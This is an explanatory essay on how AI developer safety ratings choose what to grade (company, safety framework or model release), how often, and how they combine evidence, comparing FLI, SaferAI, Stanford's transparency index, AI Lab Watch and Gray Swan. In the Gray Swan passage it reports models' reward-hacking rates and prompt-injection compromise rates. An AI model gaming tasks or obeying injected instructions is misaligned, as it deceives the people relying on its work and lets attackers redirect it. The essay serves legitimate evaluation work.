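# What to rate and how often: units, boundaries and update schedules in AI developer safety assessments

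## The existing ratings and what each one grades

AI safety ratings are published assessments of how well companies manage the risks of the advanced AI models they build. Nonprofits, university researchers and, in one case, an individual produce them, largely from public documents, and report the results as letter grades, percentages or tables of test results. One rater grades a whole company, another grades a company's written policy, and another grades individual models, so the same company can do well in one rating and badly in another.

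The rated firms are frontier AI developers, which train general-purpose models at or near the limit of what current models can do. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Raters rely heavily on two kinds of document that these companies publish.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual contents: how the company looks for risks, what level of dangerous capability triggers stronger safeguards, what those safeguards are, when the company would pause, and who decides. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, introduced the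 idea in 2023, and the first framework appeared as a pilot that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve frameworks.

A system card, or model card, is the document a developer publishes with a particular model to report the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. It describes a model that already exists, whereas a framework contains the developer's promises about future models.

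The rated unit is what a grade applies to, which may be a company, its written framework, or one model release. An indicator is one item on which the rater judges that unit, such as whether the company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. An edition is one dated publication of a recurring rating. The evidence cut-off is the date after which nothing new counts towards a grade, and it always falls before the edition comes out.

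### The raters

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a twice-yearly rating by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The rated unit is the company. FLI picks companies mainly by whether they have released the most capable models, and it includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. It chose nine for the July 2026 edition. Its staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public, such as system cards, research papers, company policies and press investigations. FLI also sent each company a 35-question survey on 20 April 2026, and five of the nine answered.

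On 3 June, the evidence cut-off, FLI handed the material to seven outside experts. Each expert gave letter grades in the domains they knew, weighing the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. FLI averaged the experts' grades for each domain, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33, an F.

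OpenAI's grade dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score was 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. A reader who sees only the letter cannot tell whether the score fell by a few hundredths or by much more.

FLI grades companies, but it bases each grade partly on smaller units. For risk assessment, the experts look at how the company tested its flagship models, which represent its current releases. For safety frameworks, they look at the published policy. Only some of the remaining indicators, such as legal structure and whistleblower protection, concern the company as an organisation.

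SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, grades only the framework. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from older high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, with five steps in between. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). For each of the 780 scores, SaferAI published the passage it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. SaferAI discloses that it helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which placed third with 24%.

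SaferAI's first ratings, from October 2024, drew on all of each company's public documents and gave marks out of 5. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, SaferAI's account of that version, reserves the phrase "strong AI risk management" for a mark above 4, which no company reached. By the July 2025 edition, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI was instead scoring frameworks on 65 criteria from 0 to 100%.

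SaferAI grades framework documents, so a company without a framework gets no score rather than a low one. Mistral promised a framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit but had not published one when Stelling and colleagues did their scoring, so their results do not include the company. FLI, by contrast, gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks.

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), or FMTI, scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models and business. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) produces the index with researchers at MIT and Princeton. Foundation models are large models on which others build applications. The index does not score how safely developers behave, so a company could in principle describe a weak practice in full and earn the credit for disclosure.

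The December 2025 edition covers 13 companies. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14, and the mean was 41, down 17 points from 2024. The researchers ask each company to submit a report on itself, and they gather the information themselves if it declines. In 2025 they gathered it for six companies, because only 30% of those they approached agreed, down from 74% the year before. They also rewrote the indicators that year, partly to cover the companies as well as the technology.

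AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of what leading companies do to avert catastrophic risks, is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. Readers can click on any cell to see the material behind the number. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the current version, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as "a collection of information". When a commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, he defended the numbers, saying that they carry real information and that he knew of no better substitute. He last updated the site on 15 September 2025, so its percentages describe the companies as they were then.

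Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, grades individual models. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks (standard tests) of how models behave as autonomous agents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task), at 0.8% over 25 scenarios, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads: attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Google thus had models near both ends of the tracker on different tests, a difference that a single company grade would hide. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it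 is also developing new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

New raters keep appearing. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit founded by two former OpenAI employees, graded five companies on six practices, according to La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta*.

| Rating | Rated unit | Companies | Criteria | Editions | Latest evidence cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (FLI) | Company | 9 | 37 indicators | November 2024, July 2025, December 2025, July 2026 | 3 June 2026 |
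| SaferAI ratings | Safety framework | 12 in Stelling and colleagues | 65 weighted criteria | October 2024, July 2025, July 2026 | Before February 2026 in Stelling and colleagues; no date found for July 2026 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Company's disclosures | 13 | 100 indicators | October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 | No date on the index's home page |
| AI Lab Watch | Company | No count in the launch post | No count in the launch post | Continuous; last update 15 September 2025 | 15 September 2025 at the latest |
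| Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) | Model | Models from at least 7 developers | 17 benchmarks | December 2026 | No date in press coverage |

The Future of Life Institute has rated one more company in each edition of its *AI Safety Index*, starting with six and rising to seven in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. On 2 December 2026 its home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition as the latest, but a new one may follow soon, since the previous winter edition came out in December.

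The latest SaferAI update on record is from July 2026, and the Future of Life Institute mentions it in its own report of that month. SaferAI may have updated its ratings since then, so readers who rely on a score should check the date on its ratings site. The detailed scores in Stelling and colleagues are older. Their 34% for Anthropic applies to the framework that the company replaced in February 2026, after the study was finished.

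These ratings share source material, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears. FLI takes its safety-framework indicators from SaferAI, along with SaferAI's underlying evidence, although FLI's experts do all the scoring. If SaferAI misread a passage in a framework, the error could reach those experts. FLI also uses AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research and adds to it. Its current-harms domain uses results from model-level tests, including Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark.

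The raters still disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from rating different units. Stelling and colleagues put Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. They report that AI Lab Watch had Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%, and FLI also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments than Google DeepMind's on some points, while the broader ratings also count work outside the framework, such as published safety research.

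### Who uses the grades

Buyers want to know about a product. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, told reporters that a firm that downloads an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can copy) and runs it on its own machines wants to know that the model "by default" has "reasonable alignment built in". The original developer's whistleblowing policy hardly matters to that firm. A buyer who rents access through the developer's own service has more reason to care about the company, since it depends on the developer to monitor misuse and fix faults, but a company grade is still indirect evidence about the product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* noted that FLI's criticism of military contracts reflects the panel's view of a policy change and does not prove that a model is unsafe.

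Stelling and colleagues name investors among the audiences for framework assessments because investors want to know how much risk they take on by owning part of a developer. The whole firm they own shares in matters to them, including subsidiaries that a rater may have left out.

Journalists tend to ask who is ahead and who has moved. In an article on FLI's latest edition, which NDTV ran as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, AFP reported near the top that Meta had risen two places and xAI had fallen three. Ranks are easy to misreport, and they exaggerate small gaps. The same article later listed DeepSeek as fifth and Z.ai as eighth, but FLI had Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth. Z.ai scored 0.88, and Alibaba Cloud, in sixth place, scored 0.87.

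Regulators have a narrower interest, because the law has begun to refer to frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their framework to the EU's AI Office. Regulators can therefore use a rating to see whether a framework contains what the law requires and where further rules might be needed, but Stelling and colleagues say they cannot judge from the framework itself whether a company does what it promises.

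Companies want to know what would raise their score. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives each company a list of improvements that it describes as achievable "with relatively modest effort". SaferAI goes into more detail, offering 780 suggestions and estimating that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 51%. Companies also dispute whether the ratings are fair to them. Mistral told AFP that FLI's framework did not suit its approach of developing models that anyone can download and modify.

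A rater can't serve all of these people equally well with one grade. Which of them it has in mind affects five decisions, which it meets in this order:

1. Unit: whether the grade is about the company, its safety framework or a single model release.
2. Boundary: whose conduct counts as the company's. FLI grades Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud, while Stanford's researchers grade Google and Alibaba, and an investor can buy shares only in the parent companies.
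3. Cut-off: when to stop collecting evidence.
4. Frequency: how often to grade again, and whether to change a grade between editions when something serious happens. FLI publishes twice a year, whereas Stanford's researchers let 19 months pass between their second and third editions.
5. Comparability: how much to hold fixed from one edition to the next, so that a journalist who writes that a company has improved is describing the company and not a change in the questions.

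## Choosing between the company, its framework and a model release

The choice of unit determines what evidence a rater can use, and each choice excludes something another rater would consider important. A rater grading frameworks reads one policy document per company, while a rater grading a model release reads its system card and tests the model. A rater grading the company can also consider anything else that bears on its conduct, including lawsuits, press investigations and the company's answers to a questionnaire.

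### The framework

Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for SaferAI's move from rating all of a company's public documents to rating only its framework.

A framework formally commits a company to managing risk from now on, while a model card or research paper may record something the company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model without a fixed list of harms, hoping to find dangers that nobody had listed. If Anthropic's current framework does not mention the practice, a rater who finds the old paper cannot tell whether the company still does it.

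Stelling and colleagues also wanted a fairer comparison. Some companies publish far more than others, so a rater who credits good practices in any document will find more to credit at a company with a large research staff, even if that company is no more careful than its smaller rivals. Finally, model cards vary in depth even between models from one company, so a score could depend on which card the rater read.

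Assessing only the frameworks also let the team read closely. The frameworks total a little over 100 pages, and the team wrote more than 100,000 words to justify its 780 scores, or about 130 words per score. Anyone who thinks Meta deserved a higher score on some criterion can look up the relevant passage and dispute it. It would be hard to justify scores in this much detail for everything a large company has published.

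A framework score measures what a company has publicly committed to do, ideally before the danger arises. Of the twelve frameworks, METR counts nine with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development.

A framework's score doesn't measure whether the company follows the framework, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company may do more than it writes down, so a careful developer with a thin document can score below a careless one with a detailed document. A company may also do less than it writes down. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. It also removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework before publishing the final version in August 2025, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceed those draft thresholds. The criteria also test whether a company describes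 a process, so a bad process can score well. For example, a company could set a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or promise an audit and then choose auditors who lack the expertise to find anything.

Stelling and colleagues answer that they chose criteria for practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a fair answer to a company that complains it does more than it writes, since the company can raise its score by documenting what it does. It does not help a reader who worries that companies break their promises, and Stelling and colleagues concede that without independent audits outsiders cannot tell which companies do more than they write and which do less.

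The argument from lasting commitments has also lost some force. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. A pledge that a company can withdraw between editions is not much more stable than a laboratory practice it can abandon, but it is easier to monitor. Anyone can compare two versions of a policy and see that a pledge has been removed, while a discontinued practice usually leaves no public trace.

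### Which document counts as the framework

A rater who grades only frameworks needs a rule for recognising one. The twelve on METR's list have titles ranging from *AGI Readiness Policy* (from the start-up Magic) to *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (from Nvidia), and they do not all deal with the same dangers. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but not AI systems that act or replicate on their own, because Cohere considers research on those risks still immature. Cohere's 8% score from SaferAI therefore partly reflects a mismatch between the framework's purpose and the one the criteria assume. The score is still useful to a reader concerned with catastrophic risk, but it is a poor guide to how well Cohere handles the harms its framework covers.

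Anthropic presented the opposite problem because it had two documents that could be graded. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Stelling and colleagues graded the May 2025 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was the more comprehensive document. This is a sensible default, since the fuller document gives the company its best chance of scoring well on the 65 criteria. METR's December 2025 list also uses the Responsible Scaling Policy.

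Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework may be more binding than its fuller policy, however, because a large developer that violates its own published framework risks a fine under California's SB-53. If Anthropic publishes the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy that law, violating it carries a penalty, while the fuller policy may be a voluntary pledge. A rater who favours firm promises, as SaferAI does, could then prefer the shorter document because a court can enforce it.

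A third option is to read both documents and score the better passage on each criterion. Suppose a company scores 50% on half the criteria and 10% on the rest in its main policy, and the reverse in its compliance document. Either document alone earns 30%, while the better passages from both earn 50%. If both documents are in force, 50% is the right score, because the company has made all of those promises. This method is unreliable where the documents conflict. If a company promises to pause in one and only to consider pausing in the other, crediting the firmer promise overstates its commitment. A workable rule is to credit a commitment from either document unless the other contradicts it, in which case the weaker wording counts, and to state which document each mark came from.

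Some companies have no framework. Stelling and colleagues name six that promised one at the AI Seoul Summit and had not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. SaferAI scored none of the eight, so Cohere, which published a framework, gets a poor mark, while DeepSeek gets none. Counting the eight as zeros would cut the median score from 18% to 10.5%. Leaving them out is defensible when assessing the quality of existing frameworks, but it misleads readers who take 18% as a measure of the industry.

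When a company has no published framework, FLI grades it on other evidence. In July 2026 it gave Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) a D- for safety frameworks while acknowledging that the company has not published one. FLI says such companies earned their marks by signing safety commitments and, in the case of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, by having dedicated safety teams. One reviewer dismissed the signatures as "generic". Of Z.ai and xAI, only xAI had a policy for the reviewers to read, so a reader comparing Z.ai's D- with xAI's D might wrongly conclude that the reviewers had read two policies and found Z.ai's slightly worse.

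### The company

The strongest reason to grade the whole company is that some dangers do not come from any one model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes this argument about law, proposing that lawmakers regulate large frontier AI developers as businesses and rely less on rules triggered by a model's properties or use. It describes three failures that testing the models would not reveal: one developer guards an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own, another fails to vet its staff and an insider sabotages its safety systems, and a third quietly abolishes the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

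Models can also be dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer whose most capable model is a skilled autonomous agent that does not know how to make biological weapons. The developer also has a much weaker model that does. A rater who tested each separately could pass both. The danger depends on whether the company lets the two models work together and on who inside the company monitors them.

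Grading by release also requires defining a release. Developers make new systems by adjusting old ones, combining them and adding software to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if every small change counts as a new model, the burden of disclosure becomes absurd, while a definition that counts fewer changes may miss an important one. They would have developers report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any of their systems, whatever the company calls them, and report major decisions in between. A rater could copy this by asking each company the same questions at each edition about all the systems it runs.

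Supporters of rules aimed at models reply that models can be sorted by the amount of computation used to train them. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives three reasons for doing this. Training computation tracks capability closely for a given type of model, it is fairly easy to measure and verify, and a high threshold spares small developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer with OpenAI's o1 models of 2024, which work through a problem before answering and improve when given more time. The smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. Yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that failed that year, so a rater who used that threshold to choose models would have skipped it.

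Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that companies are the better target by comparing medicines with banking. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something the manufacturer does later, so regulators examine drugs one by one. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so regulators examine the bank. They consider AI more like banking. The comparison with banking suits a model that customers reach through the developer's own service, because the developer can change its filters or stop monitoring misuse at any time. It suits an open-weight model less well, because a downloaded copy, like a drug, behaves the same way whatever happens at the company.

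In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend that outside auditors treat the company as a whole as the main level of analysis. They want to prevent "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines part of the company correctly but wrongly treats the result as a finding about the whole. The paper comes from a group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI developers.

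Brundage and colleagues describe four ways that auditing a single product can miss risks. The auditor may examine the flagship product and miss a riskier system elsewhere, such as an internal tool with wider permissions or a version adapted for one customer. The developer may change the product after the audit by connecting a new tool or relaxing a filter. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Finally, the servers that hold the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may be insecure even if the public service is secure, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft.

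These arguments are not independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* has more than forty authors, including Ball, Ramakrishnan and two of the SaferAI researchers who chose to grade only frameworks. The paper cautions that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. SaferAI's narrower choice is also consistent with the paper, since a rater limited to public information cannot examine a whole company the way an auditor with access to internal records can.

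Even with mostly public evidence, a company grade can capture conduct that other units miss. In its July 2026 edition, FLI reported that OpenAI had finished outside testing of its models only "after some period of broad internal use". A model rating that starts on release day would not cover that period, and a framework shows only what the company intended. FLI's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and other attempts to suppress dissent.

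Some of the best reasons for grading companies concern matters they keep private. FLI says it cannot assess how much developers spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. It also has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. Its reviewers disagreed about how to treat the silence of companies such as DeepSeek and Mistral on whistleblowing. Some saw little to evaluate, and others gave some weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

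Brundage and colleagues would solve this by giving auditors confidential access, and they define four levels of assurance according to how much the auditor sees:

- **Level 1** is a time-limited audit of one system, usually over a few weeks. The auditor tests several versions and sees a limited amount of private information.
- **Level 2** takes months at least and takes in company practices more broadly. The auditor interviews staff and reads internal safety documents.
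- **Level 3** is oversight lasting several years, in which the auditor may look into any area of concern.
- **Level 4** is continuous verification, which would detect a company that was actively trying to deceive the auditor.

In a conversation about AVERI's plans, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this last danger as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker that programmed its diesel engines to run cleanly during emissions tests. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. They propose level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The audits feasible today therefore still mainly cover one system, and for now any verdict on a whole company rests largely on what the company and the press have made public.

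Ball and Ramakrishnan raise two objections to their own proposal that also apply to ratings. The first is that a developer might split itself into several legal entities to escape the rules. They think this would be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier, and that courts already know how to deal with it. The second, which they find harder to answer, is that dangerous capabilities may spread to models well behind the frontier, whose makers no list of leading companies would include. They think the leading developers would still need separate attention, but for the rest they admit "we do not have any very good answer". Company ratings have the same gap. FLI covers nine firms, while a tester of models can include any downloadable model.

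### The model release

Hazards and safeguards differ between models, and customers buy or download particular models. eWeek reminded business readers that FLI's scores "are not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production".

A rater who grades releases can use evidence that counts for little in a company or framework score. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tests models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It follows an AI Evaluator Forum standard and its own rules on independence, and it has published its findings on GPT-5.5 separately from OpenAI. Those findings are directly relevant to deciding whether to use GPT-5.5, but they provide almost no evidence about how OpenAI treats whistleblowers.

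Most public evidence still comes from developers' own model reports, so raters need a way to judge those reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, based on consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected the developer's decisions. The first version applies only to benchmarks of chemical and biological knowledge. Developers can use it as a checklist when they write a report, and outsiders can use it to find what is missing.

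In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), Tom Reed and two co-authors applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed of spring 2025, so the comparison covers the better end of the industry's reporting. It also answers part of SaferAI's complaint about model cards. If cards vary too much to support a consistent company score, a rater can measure the variation itself. A developer can still do well on STREAM with a clear account of a dangerous model, because the standard assesses the quality of the reporting, and readers have to judge the size of the risk themselves.

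Some of what a reader would want to know will never appear in a public report. In its *Issue Brief* on reporting biological safety tests, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, proposes publishing benchmark results and a study's limitations, sharing fully specified threat models and detailed methods only with trusted networks, and keeping specific vulnerabilities private. A gap in a system card may therefore reflect caution, carelessness or embarrassment. Developers have an interest in keeping more private than they need to, but some secrecy about biological weapons is plainly reasonable. Raters could give credit when an independent tester confirms that it has seen the private material. SaferAI does something similar on some of its criteria, where a company can earn marks by submitting to outside audits.

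Comparing models is also harder than the number of published tests suggests. The monitoring tool in *Evaluation Cards* covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. Running every benchmark on every model would produce almost 3.7 million results, so the tool covers at most 2.8% of the possible combinations. Many of the missing combinations would make no sense, such as an image test for a text model. But developers also choose different tests and publish results in incompatible formats, so a buyer comparing two models may find no test in common. Raters such as Gray Swan avoid this problem by running the same tests on every model.

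A model grade also goes out of date faster than the others. The model may stay the same while its developer changes the instructions, filters and tools around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to state its assumptions and expire when those no longer hold. A model rating would therefore need to name the version and settings tested, so that customers can check whether they match the product being sold.

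### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Of the three raters below, only SaferAI puts Meta ahead of Google DeepMind overall.

| Source | What it graded | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | Framework | 20% | 21% |
| AI Lab Watch, as Stelling and colleagues report it | Company | 20% | 5% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Company | 2.08 | 1.10 |
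| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Safety frameworks domain only | C+ | D+ |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Company | 2.01 | 1.32 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Safety frameworks domain only | C | C- |

Stelling and colleagues rated Meta's framework above Google DeepMind's. They credited Meta's commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release, and marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, which also covers matters outside the framework, puts Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. In a copy of the scorecard from July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning and 13% for sharing information about risks, and gave Meta 0% for both.

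The choice of unit does not explain every difference between ratings, though. FLI's reviewers rated Google DeepMind above Meta in both editions even when they judged only the frameworks and used SaferAI's indicators. They chose their own weights, and in July 2026 they may have read newer versions of both frameworks.

SaferAI's ranking of Meta and Google DeepMind also depends on its weights. Stelling and colleagues weight four dimensions equally. Meta leads by 1 point on risk identification, 6 on risk analysis and 4 on governance, while Google DeepMind leads by 7 on risk treatment, which covers safeguards. Meta's overall lead is therefore (1 + 6 + 4 − 7) ÷ 4, or 1 point. Someone who thought safeguards mattered more could put Google DeepMind ahead by raising the weight of risk treatment from 25% to 35% and splitting the rest equally.

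Sorting FLI's six domains by what they mainly examine gives a rough check. Risk assessment and current harms mostly concern models, safety frameworks concern the document, and the other three mostly concern the company. On FLI's grade scale (C is 2.0, C- is 1.7 and so on), Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in July 2026 was about 1.15 on models, 0.9 on the company and 0.3 on the framework. Reasonable raters could therefore disagree about which framework is better, but Google DeepMind clearly leads on everything else. A headline saying that Meta manages risk better than Google DeepMind would be wrong, even though SaferAI scored Meta higher.

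### Matching the unit to the question

Many misreadings come from using one unit's grade to answer a question about another. The table below lists questions from different users and, for each, the unit whose grade comes closest to an answer.

| Who asks | Question | Best unit | What the grade leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm running an open-weight model itself | Will this model resist misuse in our product? | Model release | How it behaves with the firm's own settings and tools |
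| Firm renting access to a model | Will the developer catch misuse and fix faults? | Company, plus the model release | Changes that the developer makes after the grade |
| Investor | Could theft, sabotage or a scandal damage this business? | Company | Security, unless an auditor has private access |
| Regulator | What has the company committed itself to do? | Framework | Whether it will do it |
| Regulator or journalist | Did the company keep its promises for this model? | Framework and model release together | Anything that happened only inside the company |
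| Prospective employee | Is it safe to raise a concern here? | Company | Cases that never became public |
| Journalist | Who is ahead? | Company, with a score for each unit | How the company's individual models differ |

Checking whether a company kept a commitment takes two units, because a rater has to compare the commitment with what the company did. A rater who looked only at xAI's framework, or only at the Grok 4 release, would have missed the broken commitment.

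All of this favours separate scores for companies, frameworks and models, but a single score has advantages. Journalists will print one number anyway, so if the rater doesn't combine the scores, people who know less about them will. Separate scores also let every company advertise its best one. If ratings improve behaviour by threatening companies' reputations, as Stelling and colleagues hope, a simple ranking is probably a greater threat than a page of sub-scores.

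The cost is that a combined score lets a strong policy document make up for a badly behaved model, which is no comfort to a customer using the model. It can also depend on choices that have nothing to do with safety. FLI's July 2026 grades for xAI and Z.ai show this if they are sorted into the same three groups:

| | Models | Framework | Company | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
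| Z.ai, with FLI's D- for its framework | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Z.ai, with the framework left out | 0.85 | none | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Z.ai, with zero for the missing framework | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Z.ai scores higher than xAI if the rater gives partial credit for the missing framework or ignores it, and lower if the rater counts it as zero. The rows differ only in that choice. A reader who sees the three scores separately learns that Z.ai's models did better than xAI's, that xAI has published a framework and Z.ai has not, and that both do badly as companies. A rater can also publish a headline figure if it prints the three scores beside it and says how it treated the missing framework.

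## Turning model-level evidence into a company score

A rater that grades companies depends on evidence about particular models. Most developers offer several models, so the rater has to decide which ones count and how to combine the evidence about them.

### How raters choose a flagship

FLI relies on one flagship model per company for most of its model evidence. Tests of the flagship count towards risk assessment. Its results on four sets of safety benchmarks count towards current harms, as does evidence about the company itself, such as its military contracts. FLI's methodology has no rule for picking the flagship, though it has one for picking companies.

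In the winter 2025 edition, the flagship models for seven of the eight companies appear to have been Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-Max and GLM-4.6. Before that edition came out, FLI noted that four of the companies had released newer models.

Stanford's *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) defines a company's flagship model by a combination of the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its impact on society. The seven companies that submitted reports chose their own flagship as of May 2025, in consultation with the researchers. The definition includes no ranking of these criteria, so a company whose most capable model is not its most widely used one has some room to nominate whichever is better documented, though consulting the researchers limits that room.

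| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | FLI risk assessment, July 2026 | FLI safety benchmarks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| OpenAI | o3 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Google DeepMind (Google in the transparency index) | Gemini 2.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Muse Spark | No results |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.3 |
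| DeepSeek | R1 | V4 | V4 Pro |
| Z.ai | Not rated | GLM 5 | GLM 5.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 Max | Qwen3.6 Max preview |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Large 3 | Large 2512 |

An assessment that rates only each company's flagship model can still combine evidence from different versions of it. FLI's July 2026 evidence for xAI comes from Grok 4.1 for dangerous-capability tests, Grok 4.2 for privacy and watermarking, and Grok 4.3 for benchmarks. xAI's grade therefore doesn't describe any one model that a customer could use.

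The rule can also exclude good work on a slightly older model. A human uplift trial compares how well people perform a harmful task with and without help from an AI model. FLI concluded that no company had run one on its rated flagship, but Anthropic had run two on Claude Opus 4.6, the version before the one FLI rated. Although FLI included those trials in the evidence it gave its experts to consider, a rater who applied the rule strictly would have treated Anthropic like a company that had never run a trial. Trials with human participants take time, and companies now replace their flagships within months. A rater could solve this by accepting a trial on a recent predecessor if the company explains why the result still applies.

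### Releases that are hard to classify

Developers often sell a large model and cheaper, smaller ones under one name. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the score sheet behind Anthropic's result in the transparency index, treats Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as one flagship, Claude 4. Grouping the models causes little trouble for a transparency score, because one system card covers both and describes their training data together. It would be a bad way to score behaviour, since two models with the same documentation can respond differently to the same attack.

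The most expensive tier isn't always the most dangerous. Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without Deep Think, a mode that uses more computation to answer. According to FLI's summary, the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattack skills but did significantly worse in Deep Think mode. A rater who tested only Deep Think would have underestimated the model's cyberattack risk.

In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown software vulnerabilities and write working attacks on them without human guidance. FLI counts it among the systems that companies judged too consequential to release without robust restrictions. For its grade, however, FLI used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general release. FLI's evidence on Anthropic's cyber risk therefore concerns a model that is less capable than Mythos and whose cyberattack skills Anthropic tried to reduce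 during training, according to Anthropic's system card.

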